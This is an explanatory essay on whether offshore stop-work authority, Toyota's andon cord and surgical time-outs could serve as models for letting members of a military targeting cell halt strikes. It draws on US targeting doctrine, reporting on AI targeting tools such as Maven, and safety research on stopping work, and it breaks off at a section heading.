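# Stop-work authority, andon cords and surgical time-outs as models for halting military strikes

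## How a strike is approved and where it can be stopped

A halt right is a standing permission for any member of a team to stop an operation without first getting a superior's consent. Offshore oil and gas companies call it stop-work authority, which gives every worker the right, and usually the duty, to stop work that seems unsafe. Toyota's version is andon, a signal system that assembly workers use to call for help and, if that doesn't solve the problem in time, to stop the line. Surgical teams take a scheduled time-out just before incision to confirm the patient, procedure and site. As in these settings, several people prepare a military strike, each sees part of the evidence, and nobody can undo the last step.

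Those people form a targeting cell, the group of intelligence, operations, weapons and legal staff that prepares strikes for a commander's approval. The main public account of how an American cell works is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the U.S. joint targeting doctrine. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not released it.

### From nomination to weapon release

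Suppose an analyst studying satellite pictures concludes that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds rockets. The analyst's proposal to strike it is called a target nomination, and software can now make one too. Staff open an electronic folder for the warehouse and fill it with intelligence, planning and legal material. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse joins a list of candidate targets. According to a Pentagon manual on target development, described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), careless work at this stage could, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

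In the next step, vetting, intelligence agencies outside the cell check that the warehouse matches its description in the folder. The commander requests vetting only when the risk of a wrong description is high, or when civilians may use the site as well as soldiers. The doctrine discourages vetting every target, on the grounds that the agencies could not keep up. The commander may still strike even if an agency has doubts.

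A board or similar body must validate the warehouse as a target by checking whether hitting it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may shoot. If so, the warehouse goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Staff also compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Doctrine calls for updating this list continuously, but in practice it seems to fall behind at times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the data company Palantir that searches for civilian buildings within a chosen radius of a proposed target. The search includes other data partly because the no-strike list can be out of date.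 A check against an outdated list can miss a protected site, and outdated maps are the most likely explanation so far for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

Weapons specialists then work out which munition would destroy the warehouse, and certified staff estimate the harm to people and property around it. Under the doctrine, this estimate informs the decision, but casualty numbers alone can't determine it. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold for the region, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

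The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises on target recommendations and decisions as they arise, rather than at one fixed step in this sequence. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* likewise describes lawyers reviewing the intelligence throughout the process for planned strikes.

Planners next merge the nominations from the air, land and sea components into one ranked draft list. The commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns around this point, especially if much time has passed since validation. Orders then go to the units, which plan the mission in detail. Before somebody releases the weapon, and throughout the engagement, the force keeps checking that the object in its sights is the one on the list.

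### Who sees what

The staff who do this work see different information. Intelligence officers have the raw material, including pictures, intercepts and any doubts the analysts had. Operations officers know which aircraft and missiles are free and what else is happening nearby. Weapons specialists study the warehouse's size and construction, and the staff who estimate civilian harm study the area around it. Civil affairs officers advise on protected sites. The lawyer mostly sees the case the others have assembled.

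The commander sees much less than this. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, staff condense each thick folder into a short target brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. The crew, by contrast, may have the most recent view of the warehouse but little idea of why it is on the list, which is one reason the doctrine urges headquarters to pass its reasoning down to unit planners.

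The person best placed to notice a mistake may have no power to stop the strike. An imagery analyst who spots children's bicycles outside a target warehouse an hour before impact can tell a supervisor, who can alert the operations desk, which can then inform the commander. A halt right would let the analyst pause the strike first and explain afterwards.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan strikes in advance and usually have hours or days to check them. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He blamed rules that required complete certainty of no civilian damage at some sites, and thought the United States had missed a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of similar restrictions in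 Afghanistan.

Dynamic targeting covers strikes on targets that appear during operations, when staff have minutes or less to check them. A rocket launcher, for example, might roll out of a tunnel, fire, and be gone in ten minutes. In that time the force has to find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and engage. The same general standards of evidence apply, but the doctrine accepts that staff may know less about such a target before they hit it. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a window for authorising a strike that commanders measure in seconds.

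Faster strikes also involve fewer people who might object. A single aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can detect and engage a target with a much shorter approval process. For the most urgent targets, the doctrine advises commanders to decide as much as possible before a specific target is seen, including how much risk to civilians they will accept, and to give the authority to engage to whichever control post has the best information.

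The crew can still stop a strike. One night in 2010, Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot who later became a general, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from four directions inside a town. By Cantwell's account, the law and the rules of engagement allowed the two F-16s to bomb the buildings. The pilots held back because the bombs would have wrecked the surrounding houses and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived fifteen minutes later. This is one case, told by the man who made the decision, but it shows that minutes can be enough time to stop a strike when the person with doubts also controls the weapon's release.

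### Holds, cancellations and the last moment to stop

Cantwell's decision turned out to be a pause, although the pilots could not have known that when they made it. Any rule about halting has to distinguish a hold from a cancellation. A hold is a temporary stop that lasts until someone answers a stated question, such as whether the bicycles belong to children who are inside the warehouse now. A cancellation is a decision not to carry out the strike at all. An analyst could have the right to impose a hold but not to cancel. The lifting authority, which is the person or body that may end a hold and let the operation resume, could be the commander who approved the strike or someone else.

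Cancelling is also the more serious step militarily. The doctrine warns that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make attacks on the rest ineffective. For example, if aircraft can pass safely only once three radars are disabled, sparing one may prevent the whole raid.

| Stage | Deliberate strike | Dynamic strike |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Hours to weeks. Staff can query the folder, and the commander can leave the target off the list. | Minutes or less. Little remains to discuss if the commander settled the criteria in advance. |
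| After approval, before release | Often hours, while units plan and travel. The commander can cancel, and the crew can hold fire if the target no longer matches. | Minutes or seconds. The crew may be the only people who can act in time. |
| After release | The weapon sets the limit. | The weapon sets the limit, and the flight is often short. |

The doctrine provides for changes to a strike decision in the middle stage. When sensors detect a planned target again during the operation, staff may confirm the mission, divert it, give it another target or cancel it.

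Whether a strike can be stopped after release depends on the weapon's design. A satellite-guided bomb will normally fly on to its set coordinates even if new information arrives. A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of laser light, so an operator who is still aiming the laser can move the spot onto empty ground in the last seconds. Controllers can redirect newer Tomahawk cruise missiles to a different target over a data link, and some loitering munitions, which circle before they dive, can be ordered to break off. Few of these weapons can be paused while someone checks a concern, so a hold called after release usually has to become a cancellation to have any effect. Anyone allowed to call a hold therefore needs a direct line to the person controlling the weapon.

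### What Maven changes

A decision-support tool is software that finds, ranks or describes targets for the people who make strike decisions. The largest American one is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The project behind it began in 2017 as a way to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system now merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, suggests which unit should strike a target, and drafts options that include the munition and the direction of attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced eight or nine separate systems. Since late 2024, language models have let users ask for lists of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new list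 within minutes. Every American regional command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury, illustrates the pace of strikes. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) puts the first day's total at ten times what the military could process before Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day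 before language models were added and 5,000 with them.

The 86-second figure is not a measure of how long a reviewer spent on each target. Many people work in parallel, and regional commands keep target folders for their war plans long before a war, so staff may have approved much of the first day's list without time pressure. Old folders are also risky, because conditions can change after a target is validated. The figures are more informative about the later weeks, when the system was generating new lists from the results of earlier strikes and checking had to roughly keep pace with the campaign.

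Maven also removes pauses that worked as safeguards, though nobody designed them that way. When a target had to pass through eight systems and several desks, someone could question it at each hand-over. Stanley described going from identifying a target to acting on it within one system, and presented this as the great advance. Questioning a target also becomes harder, because a person who receives a machine's nomination may be unable to find out how the machine arrived at it, whereas they could call a human analyst and ask. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those results are old and newer versions probably perform better, but they show how sharply performance can drop when conditions change.

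Software can also add checks. Users of Palantir's civilian-harm tool can require several searches at different points in the process and bring in news reports or phone-location data that a human team would never have time to review. This makes a strike easier to stop only if someone has the time and authority to act on the results.

### When a strike proceeds unless someone objects

In June, Bloomberg reported on the April 2026 doctrine after seeing internal documents. Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that a human operator starts each action under existing procedure, while the new text envisages systems in which AI starts some steps under human supervision. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's tools do not select and strike targets on their own. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's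 blog, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the doctrine includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output.

Wondrasek also writes that the human monitor holds a veto. That would be close to a right to halt a strike, but Amoussou mentions no such power, and it would be unwise to draft a rule that assumes the veto exists until the Pentagon publishes the text. The nearest official document is the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), which lists a new edition of the service's targeting manual, released on 1 May 2026. That edition incorporates updates from the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. The entry does not mention AI.

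It is also unclear which steps the software may start. Letting it start preparing a strike while people watch matters more than letting it search for imagery, because the strike can then go ahead if nobody objects. Suppose a cell receives 1,000 target nominations in a day, ten of them mistaken, and has enough reviewers to examine 600 properly (the numbers are invented). If every strike needs a person's approval, the other 400 wait, including four of the mistakes on average. If strikes go ahead unless someone objects, the 400 proceed, including those four mistakes. The reviewers are equally skilled and diligent in both cases, but in the second, only an objection made in time can stop a strike.

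The calculated contrast shrinks if reviewers in the first cell clear their backlog by approving what they have not read. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become a formality as people defer to the machine. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. A cell can therefore gradually come to operate under the second arrangement without any change to the written procedure for the first.

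An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, rather than act as a last-minute override on single targets. That is sensible advice for faults that repeat, but it offers little help in the warehouse case, where the software may be working as intended and one database entry is wrong. Catching that error takes someone who happens to know the entry is wrong and can stop the strike without having to show that the system is broken.

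Nearly all the military AI bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 require some form of human control, and several require a way to override the machine. Just Security points out that the bills don't specify how much time and information the human needs for that control to work.

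## Stop-work authority in offshore oil and gas

US offshore regulations are more specific than those Senate bills about who may stop an operation and who may restart it. Companies that drill or produce on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control, must run a safety management programme, and a 2013 amendment required that programme to include stop-work authority. The requirement is in section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. Its 2013 wording was unchanged in August 2026, although regulators had amended several neighbouring sections that June.

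### Who may stop and who may restart

Everyone working on the facility, including contractors, may stop anyone's work or decline a task assigned to them on the grounds of "imminent risk or danger". This means any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. A worker who is mistaken about the danger can therefore still have had good grounds.

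Anyone who receives the call to stop must comply immediately, regardless of rank. The person in charge must then bring the job to an orderly halt, because stopping abruptly on a rig can itself be dangerous.

Only the facility's designated holder of "ultimate work authority", who makes the final decisions there, can restart the work. Everyone on board must know who holds this authority at any given time. The holder may let work resume after determining that the danger does not exist or no longer exists, and the operator must document the decision as soon as practicable. The rule gives the worker who called the stop no say in the decision, and it does not require the holder to be independent of the schedule that the stop disrupted.

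Operators must teach the stop-work procedure to new personnel, review it at every safety meeting, and keep records of this training for two years. They don't have to count stops, and they only have to record the decision to resume work, so a job that someone stops and then abandons needs no entry. These records can show that workers have been told about their authority, but they provide little evidence of whether workers use it.

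### One stop from first doubt to restart

Suppose a crew on a drilling rig is moving a heavy pump across the deck by crane. That morning their supervisor took them through a job safety analysis, which lists the steps in the job and the hazards of each. It included the standard statement on stop-work authority, everyone signed it, and the person in charge of the facility approved it. The pump is a metre off the deck when a contractor's deckhand notices what look like broken strands in one of the slings.

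A deckhand sees marks on the sling holding a pump and isn't sure whether they are damage or grease. A falling pump could kill someone, so the deckhand shouts for the lift to stop. The crane operator works for a different company and has twenty years' more experience, but still has to obey. The supervisor can't leave the pump hanging, so they clear the area and tell the operator to lower it. The lift is now on hold, and the crew has to determine whether the sling is sound.

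The rig's manager, who has ultimate work authority, comes down with someone qualified to inspect lifting gear. If the strands are broken, the crew fits a new sling and the manager decides that the danger has passed. If the marks were grease, the manager decides that there was no danger. Either way, the manager records the decision and the lift goes ahead. A deckhand who still distrusts the sling can refuse to work near the load and can report the condition to the regulator, but can't keep the hold in place.

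This is an easy case, because the deckhand can point at the fault and the crew can put the pump down while they check.

### Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 BP was drilling the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean. Both companies had programmes that let any employee stop hazardous work, but these did not prevent the disaster of 20 April. The crew was sealing the well for temporary abandonment when oil and gas surged up it and exploded. Eleven people died, 17 were seriously injured and the rig sank.

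The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that workers who do not clearly understand the risks will struggle to recognise when a major safeguard has failed, and so are less likely to stop the job. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a United Steelworkers guide for union negotiators, reprints this finding with others from the board.

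The right to stop work was of little use to the crew on Deepwater Horizon because they believed the well had passed its negative pressure test. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside a well before leaving it and watches for anything flowing in, which would mean that the seal is leaking. The crew got abnormal readings and discussed them, and anyone in that discussion could have stopped the job, but they accepted the test as a pass. Donald Holmstrom, a retired Chemical Safety Board official, said at a 2018 workshop that procedures on the rig often lacked a specific goal or any trigger that would mark a test as failed, and that workers had no part in deciding what to do when results departed from expectations (National Academies, *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment*, 2018).

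Fear may also have played a part, though the evidence is less direct. In a review of the rig's safety culture shortly before the accident, only 46.3 percent of the workers asked felt they could report a risky situation they had caused themselves, such as by dropping something from a height, without fear of reprisal. Workers who feared admitting their own mistakes might still have been willing to stop someone else's work. But one participant had seen colleagues lose their jobs over observation cards, on which workers reported how others carried out their tasks.

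Those cards dealt mainly with personal safety, such as slips, falls and protective clothing. The threat to the rig involved process safety, which means keeping oil and gas under control. On the day of the explosion, people on board were celebrating a record low injury rate.

Workers also find it easier to stop work over personal safety, because the rules are simple and breaches are easy to see. Chris Connor, who managed a rig for the drilling company Seadrill, recalled in the National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018) that a roustabout, or deck labourer, once stopped him and a company vice president because they weren't wearing gloves. Ajay Shah of Chevron observed in the National Academies' *Important Messages and Potential Next Steps* (2018) that with process safety, a worker may have only a gut feeling that something is wrong, which may not be enough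 to make them act. Many doubts in a targeting cell are probably of this second sort, since an analyst rarely has a visible breach to point to.

The Chemical Safety Board also criticised the 2013 rule for making imminent danger the test for stopping work. A well has several barriers against a blowout, so the failure of one may not put anyone in immediate danger, but the board thought losing a critical barrier should be reason enough to stop.

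The offshore rule's "imminent danger" standard would be hard to adapt to military strikes, because most strikes are lethal by design and nearly every target would meet it. A missed check is a more usable ground for a hold. For example, an analyst could call one because nobody had compared a warehouse with a current no-strike list, even without evidence that civilians were inside.

Written policies failed to prevent other accidents. In 1999 workers at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, were replacing a pipe on a tower while the unit was running. Naphtha spilled onto the hot tower and ignited, killing four of them. The board pointed out that stopping a job like this can mean contradicting a supervisor and paying for idle contractors, and it judged stop-work authority less effective than good planning. In 2007 a fire in a tunnel at an Xcel Energy hydroelectric plant in Colorado killed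 five workers during a repainting job. The contract let Xcel's employees stop the work but gave the painting crew no such authority.

These cases can't show how well stop-work authority works overall. The board investigates accidents, so its cases leave out the times when somebody prevented an explosion by stopping the job.

### What makes stopping hard

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) draws on ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The study found that explicit authority to stop work does not make stopping easy, and that the decision depends on procedures, colleagues and technical circumstances as well as the worker's own willingness.

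Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise the focus groups' finding that workers could hold back from stopping work because they feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk, or doubted that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security also affected their decisions. Support from managers and teammates helped, as did a written policy, which workers could cite as their reason for stopping.

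David Provan, who worked on the focus groups, later described another obstacle in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of The Safety of Work, a podcast he co-hosts. Having to explain themselves to a supervisor or ring a call centre gave workers one more reason to keep working. Greenshields (2017) came to a similar view in a master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, after interviewing six people from safety-critical industries in western Canada. Bureaucracy and the possibility of a reprimand made formal schemes counterproductive, while a casual warning to a co-worker appeared more effective.

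Six interviews are weak support for such a sweeping title. But both accounts describe paperwork as a burden. That is a problem for a targeting cell, where a hold needs a stated question. One compromise would be to let the analyst state the question in a single sentence and leave any fuller report until after the hold.

### Six crews at a water utility

Havinga watched crews decide whether to stop work, whereas focus groups depend on what people remember and choose to tell. He spent three months at a water utility studying how its safety system affected daily work, and rode along with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all, who repaired leaks, burst mains, valves and hydrants. He had not set out to study stopping. On The Safety of Work, he described overhearing two fairly new operators discuss when to hand a job on, and realising that he had been watching people stop work all along.

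Havinga and colleagues counted as a stop every case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members. By this definition, stops were common, occurring on more than half of the days Havinga observed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of their observed jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Two-person crews with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average.

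Usually the crew returned the job to the scheduling office and explained what the next crew would need. The next crew might have better tools, more people or more of its shift left. Some repairs were postponed so that households would not lose water around dinner time. Operators also told Havinga they had stopped work because of fatigue or to avoid making noise at night.

The operators did not think of these as safety decisions. New staff learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade, and the schedulers accepted the crew's assessment without making anyone defend it. Handing over a job could still improve safety, because a larger crew or better equipment can make the work less dangerous.

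Written procedures had much less influence. Crews filled in checklists for common hazardous activities and were supposed to cancel the job if they couldn't meet a requirement, unless they had special permission. All but one crew pointed to items they considered impossible to meet. Some ticked those items, and others crossed them or left them blank. They then did the work anyway, because the next crew would have the same tools and the same list.

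Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. The job was in a railway corridor, where a railway observer had to be present, and the operator knew this without opening the checklist. Stopping was useful in that case because the utility could arrange for an observer to come.

Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water or when they had already dug a hole that would endanger passers-by. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on.

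The paper therefore questions whether stop-work policies and assertiveness training, which teaches people to challenge superiors, are the best support. Both assume that stopping work is difficult and significant, and that safety has been achieved once work stops. For these crews, stopping was routine, and they were concerned with how to get the job done afterwards. The paper also cites earlier aviation research in which such training made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but the wider programmes that included it did not measurably improve safety.

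They recommend giving crews other ways to complete a job and a part in planning it, and teaching the handover of work as a normal skill. On the podcast, Havinga gave the example of a specialist asbestos team. A crew that finds asbestos is more likely to stop if it can pass the job to specialists.

This is good evidence that stopping can become routine, but much weaker evidence that policies and training don't help. Havinga did not compare the organisation with another, and the operators said it mattered that people took their concerns seriously and did not punish those who stopped. A good policy is meant to ensure both. The definition also includes a lot of ordinary rescheduling. Leaving a six-hour job for tomorrow's crew is little evidence of how someone would behave with a supervisor pressing them to continue.

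Havinga accepts that every organisation probably faces difficult decisions about stopping work. He also thinks this utility made stopping easier by dividing the planning among schedulers, supervisors and crews, so an operator who stopped was not defying a single boss. Many of the leaks also did not need immediate repair.

A targeting cell could still use the finding about alternatives. An analyst will probably find it easier to call a hold on the warehouse if a drone can take another look or the strike can move to a later slot than if the only options are to bomb or spare it. Dynamic targeting is harder because it often resembles the urgent job that the water crews went ahead with when there was no replacement crew.

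### Blame and reprisal

The offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility and authority" to stop. The United Steelworkers guide includes the Chemical Safety Board's objection to the word "responsibility", which is that if workers have a duty to stop, a company can blame them when they don't. After the Tosco fire, the refinery's managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The ISHN trade article *Worker engagement requires enabling workers to speak up* says some organisations name the worker's failure to stop as the root cause of an incident. Companies often require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and Havinga and colleagues note that such policies provide a way to hold workers accountable after an accident.

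The duty could also discourage workers from looking for danger. The board warned that they might try to ignore certain activities to avoid being at fault later. British offshore regulations, by contrast, give safety representatives their powers without imposing a duty to use them. In Norway, an offshore safety representative who halts work is not liable for the company's losses.

Connor takes the opposite view and told the National Academies workshop that the name should be "stop-work obligation". His rig rose from 17th to first among the 19 in its division in about 14 months. But he had also enforced permits more strictly and helped run a leadership course, so the ranking is weak evidence for an obligation to stop work.

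The British and Norwegian approach looks safer for a targeting cell, because a junior analyst with a duty to halt could become a scapegoat after a mistaken strike, even if they had seen only one image for a few seconds.

Workers can also get into trouble for stopping work. US law protects employees who refuse to do dangerous work themselves, but it does not give them the same protection for stopping the work of others, according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*. Shah told the National Academies workshop that stories about workers who lost their jobs over a stop tend to spread, while nobody hears about those who kept theirs. He acknowledged that the mere belief that a stop can lead to dismissal may deter people. Shell responded with a recognition programme that rewards workers for using the authority.

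The United Steelworkers union accepts much of this criticism but still wants stop-work authority. It proposes bargaining over the procedure, so that the right rests on a contract as well as on company policy. It says the contract should forbid management from blaming workers who did not stop work, and should avoid words such as "obligation". The union also advises workers to act as a group where they can, because it thinks this makes retaliation much less likely.

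The agreements in its guide differ most in how they handle a restart. At Delaware City Refining, an unresolved dispute goes from the supervisor and union steward to the department manager and local union president, who report to the refinery manager. Employees lose no pay or seniority, even if there turns out to have been no danger. An agreement with Chevron Phillips Chemical allows work to resume only after the affected staff reach a consensus. In the steel industry, an agreement with Cleveland-Cliffs lets the union take a dispute directly to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off that job in the meantime.

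Each of these involves somebody outside management in settling the dispute, which the offshore rule does not do. They also take time, so a cell could use something like arbitration for a warehouse it plans to strike next week, but not for a rocket launcher that will be gone in ten minutes.

The union gives no figures on whether workers under these agreements stop work more often or have fewer accidents, and says there are few studies of American stop-work programmes in general. California's 2017 safety rule for oil refineries requires better records. It lets any employee refuse a dangerous task or recommend shutting down a process, and lets the qualified operator in charge shut it down without asking management. The employer has to document every such recommendation and every shutdown. A targeting cell that kept the same two kinds of record could later compare the doubts people raised with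 the strikes that somebody halted.

Few of the offshore workers covered by the federal rule have a union to bargain for them. Rick Engler, then a member of the Chemical Safety Board and later a co-author of the union's guide, told the National Academies workshop that there are essentially no trade unions working offshore in the Gulf of Mexico. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster, Britain introduced regulations in 1989 that let offshore workers elect safety representatives, who need not belong to a union. Some people there still worry that serving as a representative can harm a career.

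The Chemical Safety Board wanted American offshore workers to have elected representatives too, and to be able to call in the regulator if a dispute over a stop continued. US law bars service members from forming unions, so the right to call in an outside body is the more realistic protection for a targeting cell to copy.

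## The andon cord at Toyota

When a worker on a Toyota assembly line pulls the andon cord above the line or presses a button, the line keeps moving while a team leader comes to help. Offshore crews instead stop the job before finding out whether anything is wrong.

Many descriptions, including some of Toyota's own, leave out the delay between the pull and the line stopping. Toyota Europe describes a pull as "literally stopping the production line". According to Toyota UK's online guide *Andon*, a pull halts production automatically. A reader of the guide pointed out that Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, described the cord as an alert. Toyota UK replied that both versions were essentially correct, but its explanation that there is time to deal with the problem before the line stops fits only the Kentucky version.

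### The fixed-position stop

Each worker on the line repeats the same job on one car after another, and each repetition is a work cycle. Under the fixed-position stop, when someone signals a problem, the line keeps moving until the end of the current cycle and stops there unless someone solves the problem first.

The Lean Thinker's *Learning To Sensei* (2009) gives timings for a worker who bolts in car seats on a cycle of about 55 seconds. Marks on the floor divide the work area into tenths, so anyone can see how far the car has travelled. In the table below, the faulty bolt and the timings at 40 and 50 seconds are hypothetical.

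| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car enters the worker's stretch of floor. |
| 31 | The worker should have finished the front seat bolts by now, but one will not tighten. |
| 33 | The car passes the sixth mark, which shows that the job is behind. The worker pulls the cord. A yellow lamp lights up for that station and a tune plays. |
| 40 | The team leader reaches the car, which is still moving. |
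| 50 | The leader has fitted a new bolt and pulls the cord again, which cancels the stop. |
| 55 | The car moves on to the next station. Without the second pull, the line would stop here. |

If the leader finds damage that a new bolt can't fix, the line stops at second 55 and the lamp turns red. The line also stops if no leader comes, according to Gemba Academy, a training company. The worker only has to raise the doubt, and somebody else has to act to keep the line running. When a targeting analyst raises a question, the strike usually stays on schedule while the question waits for an answer. A timed hold would have to halt the strike unless someone resolved the question in time.

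The leader in this example has 22 seconds. Consultant Mark Graban's Lean Blog post *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* gives the usual range as perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, based on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier.

Toyota had three reasons for keeping the line running after a worker pulled the cord, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System*. Workers were reluctant to pull a cord that would immediately stop the whole line. Many problems were also small enough to fix within one cycle. And stopping mid-cycle leaves everyone with a half-finished job, which leads to confusion, defects and safety problems when they start again.

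The first reason bears directly on a right to halt strikes, because Toyota made mistaken calls less disruptive. A worker who calls about a bolt that turns out to be fine takes up a few seconds of the leader's time, whereas the deckhand who mistakes grease for broken strands holds up a crane.

Even a stop that goes ahead rarely halts the whole factory. Liker and Meier describe lines divided into segments, with small buffers of cars between them that hold at most about ten minutes of work in total. When one segment stops, the next can keep working on the cars in the buffer.

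### Stopping at the defect

The idea behind the cord is jidoka, which Toyota loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". It means building quality into each step by stopping at a defect, so that faulty work isn't passed on. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a power loom that stopped itself when a thread broke. An ordinary loom would have kept weaving faulty cloth until someone noticed. The cord applies the same idea to an assembly line, where workers spot the defects.

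Stopping early makes sense because defects become harder to reach. A mechanic can correct a steering wheel at the end of the line, but by then a wiring harness lies deep inside the car. Toyota does make exceptions. In Lean Blog (2012), Graban recounts a visit to the company's Takaoka plant in Japan with a guide, Brad Schmidt, who described leaders choosing between a $1 million loss from stopping now and a $10 million loss later. Some known defects therefore move down the line for repair at the end. A targeting cell can't make an equivalent repair after a strike, so the prospect of fixing a problem later is never a good reason to lift a hold.

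### Someone has to come

At Takaoka, Graban saw workers pull the cords almost constantly, but the line stopped only once during his visit. The plant had about one team leader for every eight workers, and leaders arrived within seconds. They usually solved the problem, or found that there wasn't one, before the line reached its stopping point.

Leaders can respond this quickly only if they are free. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* retells a story about Taiichi Ohno, who laid much of the groundwork for Toyota's production system, from a book by Takehiko Harada. Someone asked Ohno how to write standard instructions for support staff, who can't know where the next problem will occur. Harada condensed the answer to "When it flashes, go." He also warned against giving leaders routine production work when no lamp was lit, because it would make them late for the next call. In quiet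 periods they were supposed to investigate the causes of earlier calls, so that workers would not keep pulling the cord for the same fault.

Pulling the cord does little good if no team leader is free to respond. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* quotes an anonymous review by a logistics employee at a West Virginia plant of Hino, then a Toyota subsidiary. According to the review, the plant was short of staff in 2019, and team leaders were normally covering empty stations and "not really available to lead their team". One anonymous review is weak evidence about the plant, but it illustrates how understaffing could leave a call for help unanswered. Graban has also seen a hospital route its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

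A stop signal is only as useful as the response to it. Liker and Meier advise companies not to install a stop cord until the process is fairly stable and the leaders are in place, because too many calls would overwhelm the people who answer them. A targeting cell could be overwhelmed quickly. Suppose analysts call ten holds an hour and each takes an officer 20 minutes to resolve. The cell would need at least four officers who do nothing else. With only two, the queue would grow all day, and the commander would soon want to know which analysts were calling so many holds.

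### How often workers pull the cord

The two best-known figures for how often workers pull the cord at Georgetown are far apart. Schifferes's *The triumph of lean production* (2007), a BBC report from the plant, gives 2,000 times a week. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* gives 5,000 times a day, which he took from the plant's own virtual tour. Over a five-day week that would be 25,000 pulls, more than twelve times the BBC's number.

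The tour's figure appears to count every call for help. According to the tour's text, workers pull the cord when they fall behind, have a problem with parts or quality, or need help for any other reason. The plant was building about 2,000 vehicles a day, so 5,000 calls come to about two and a half per vehicle, spread over everyone who works on it.

Schifferes did not define the lower figure or give a source for it. It could cover only one line or one kind of pull. He also described a pull as stopping the line, so someone at the plant may have given him a count of actual stops, though this is a guess. That would reconcile the numbers, since most calls don't lead to a stop, and 400 stops out of 5,000 calls a day is 8 percent.

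A third figure comes from NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports an estimate by Gary Convis, the plant's vice president for manufacturing, of about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and 30 minutes of stopped production per shift. At the plant's later output of roughly 900 cars a day, that would be one pull for every nine cars, compared with one for every five from the BBC's figure for Georgetown. Both rates are far below the virtual tour's, which suggests that plants count different things or that their habits differ widely.

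Schifferes also reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord only twice a week. He gave no source for this figure either, and did not mention whether they had another way to call for help. The popular claim that Toyota's workers pulled the cord a thousand times as often rests on these two undefined counts. The ratio is unreliable, but even if both figures are badly off, Dearborn's workers hardly used the cord, and a new plant is unlikely to have had so few problems.

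### Fremont before and after

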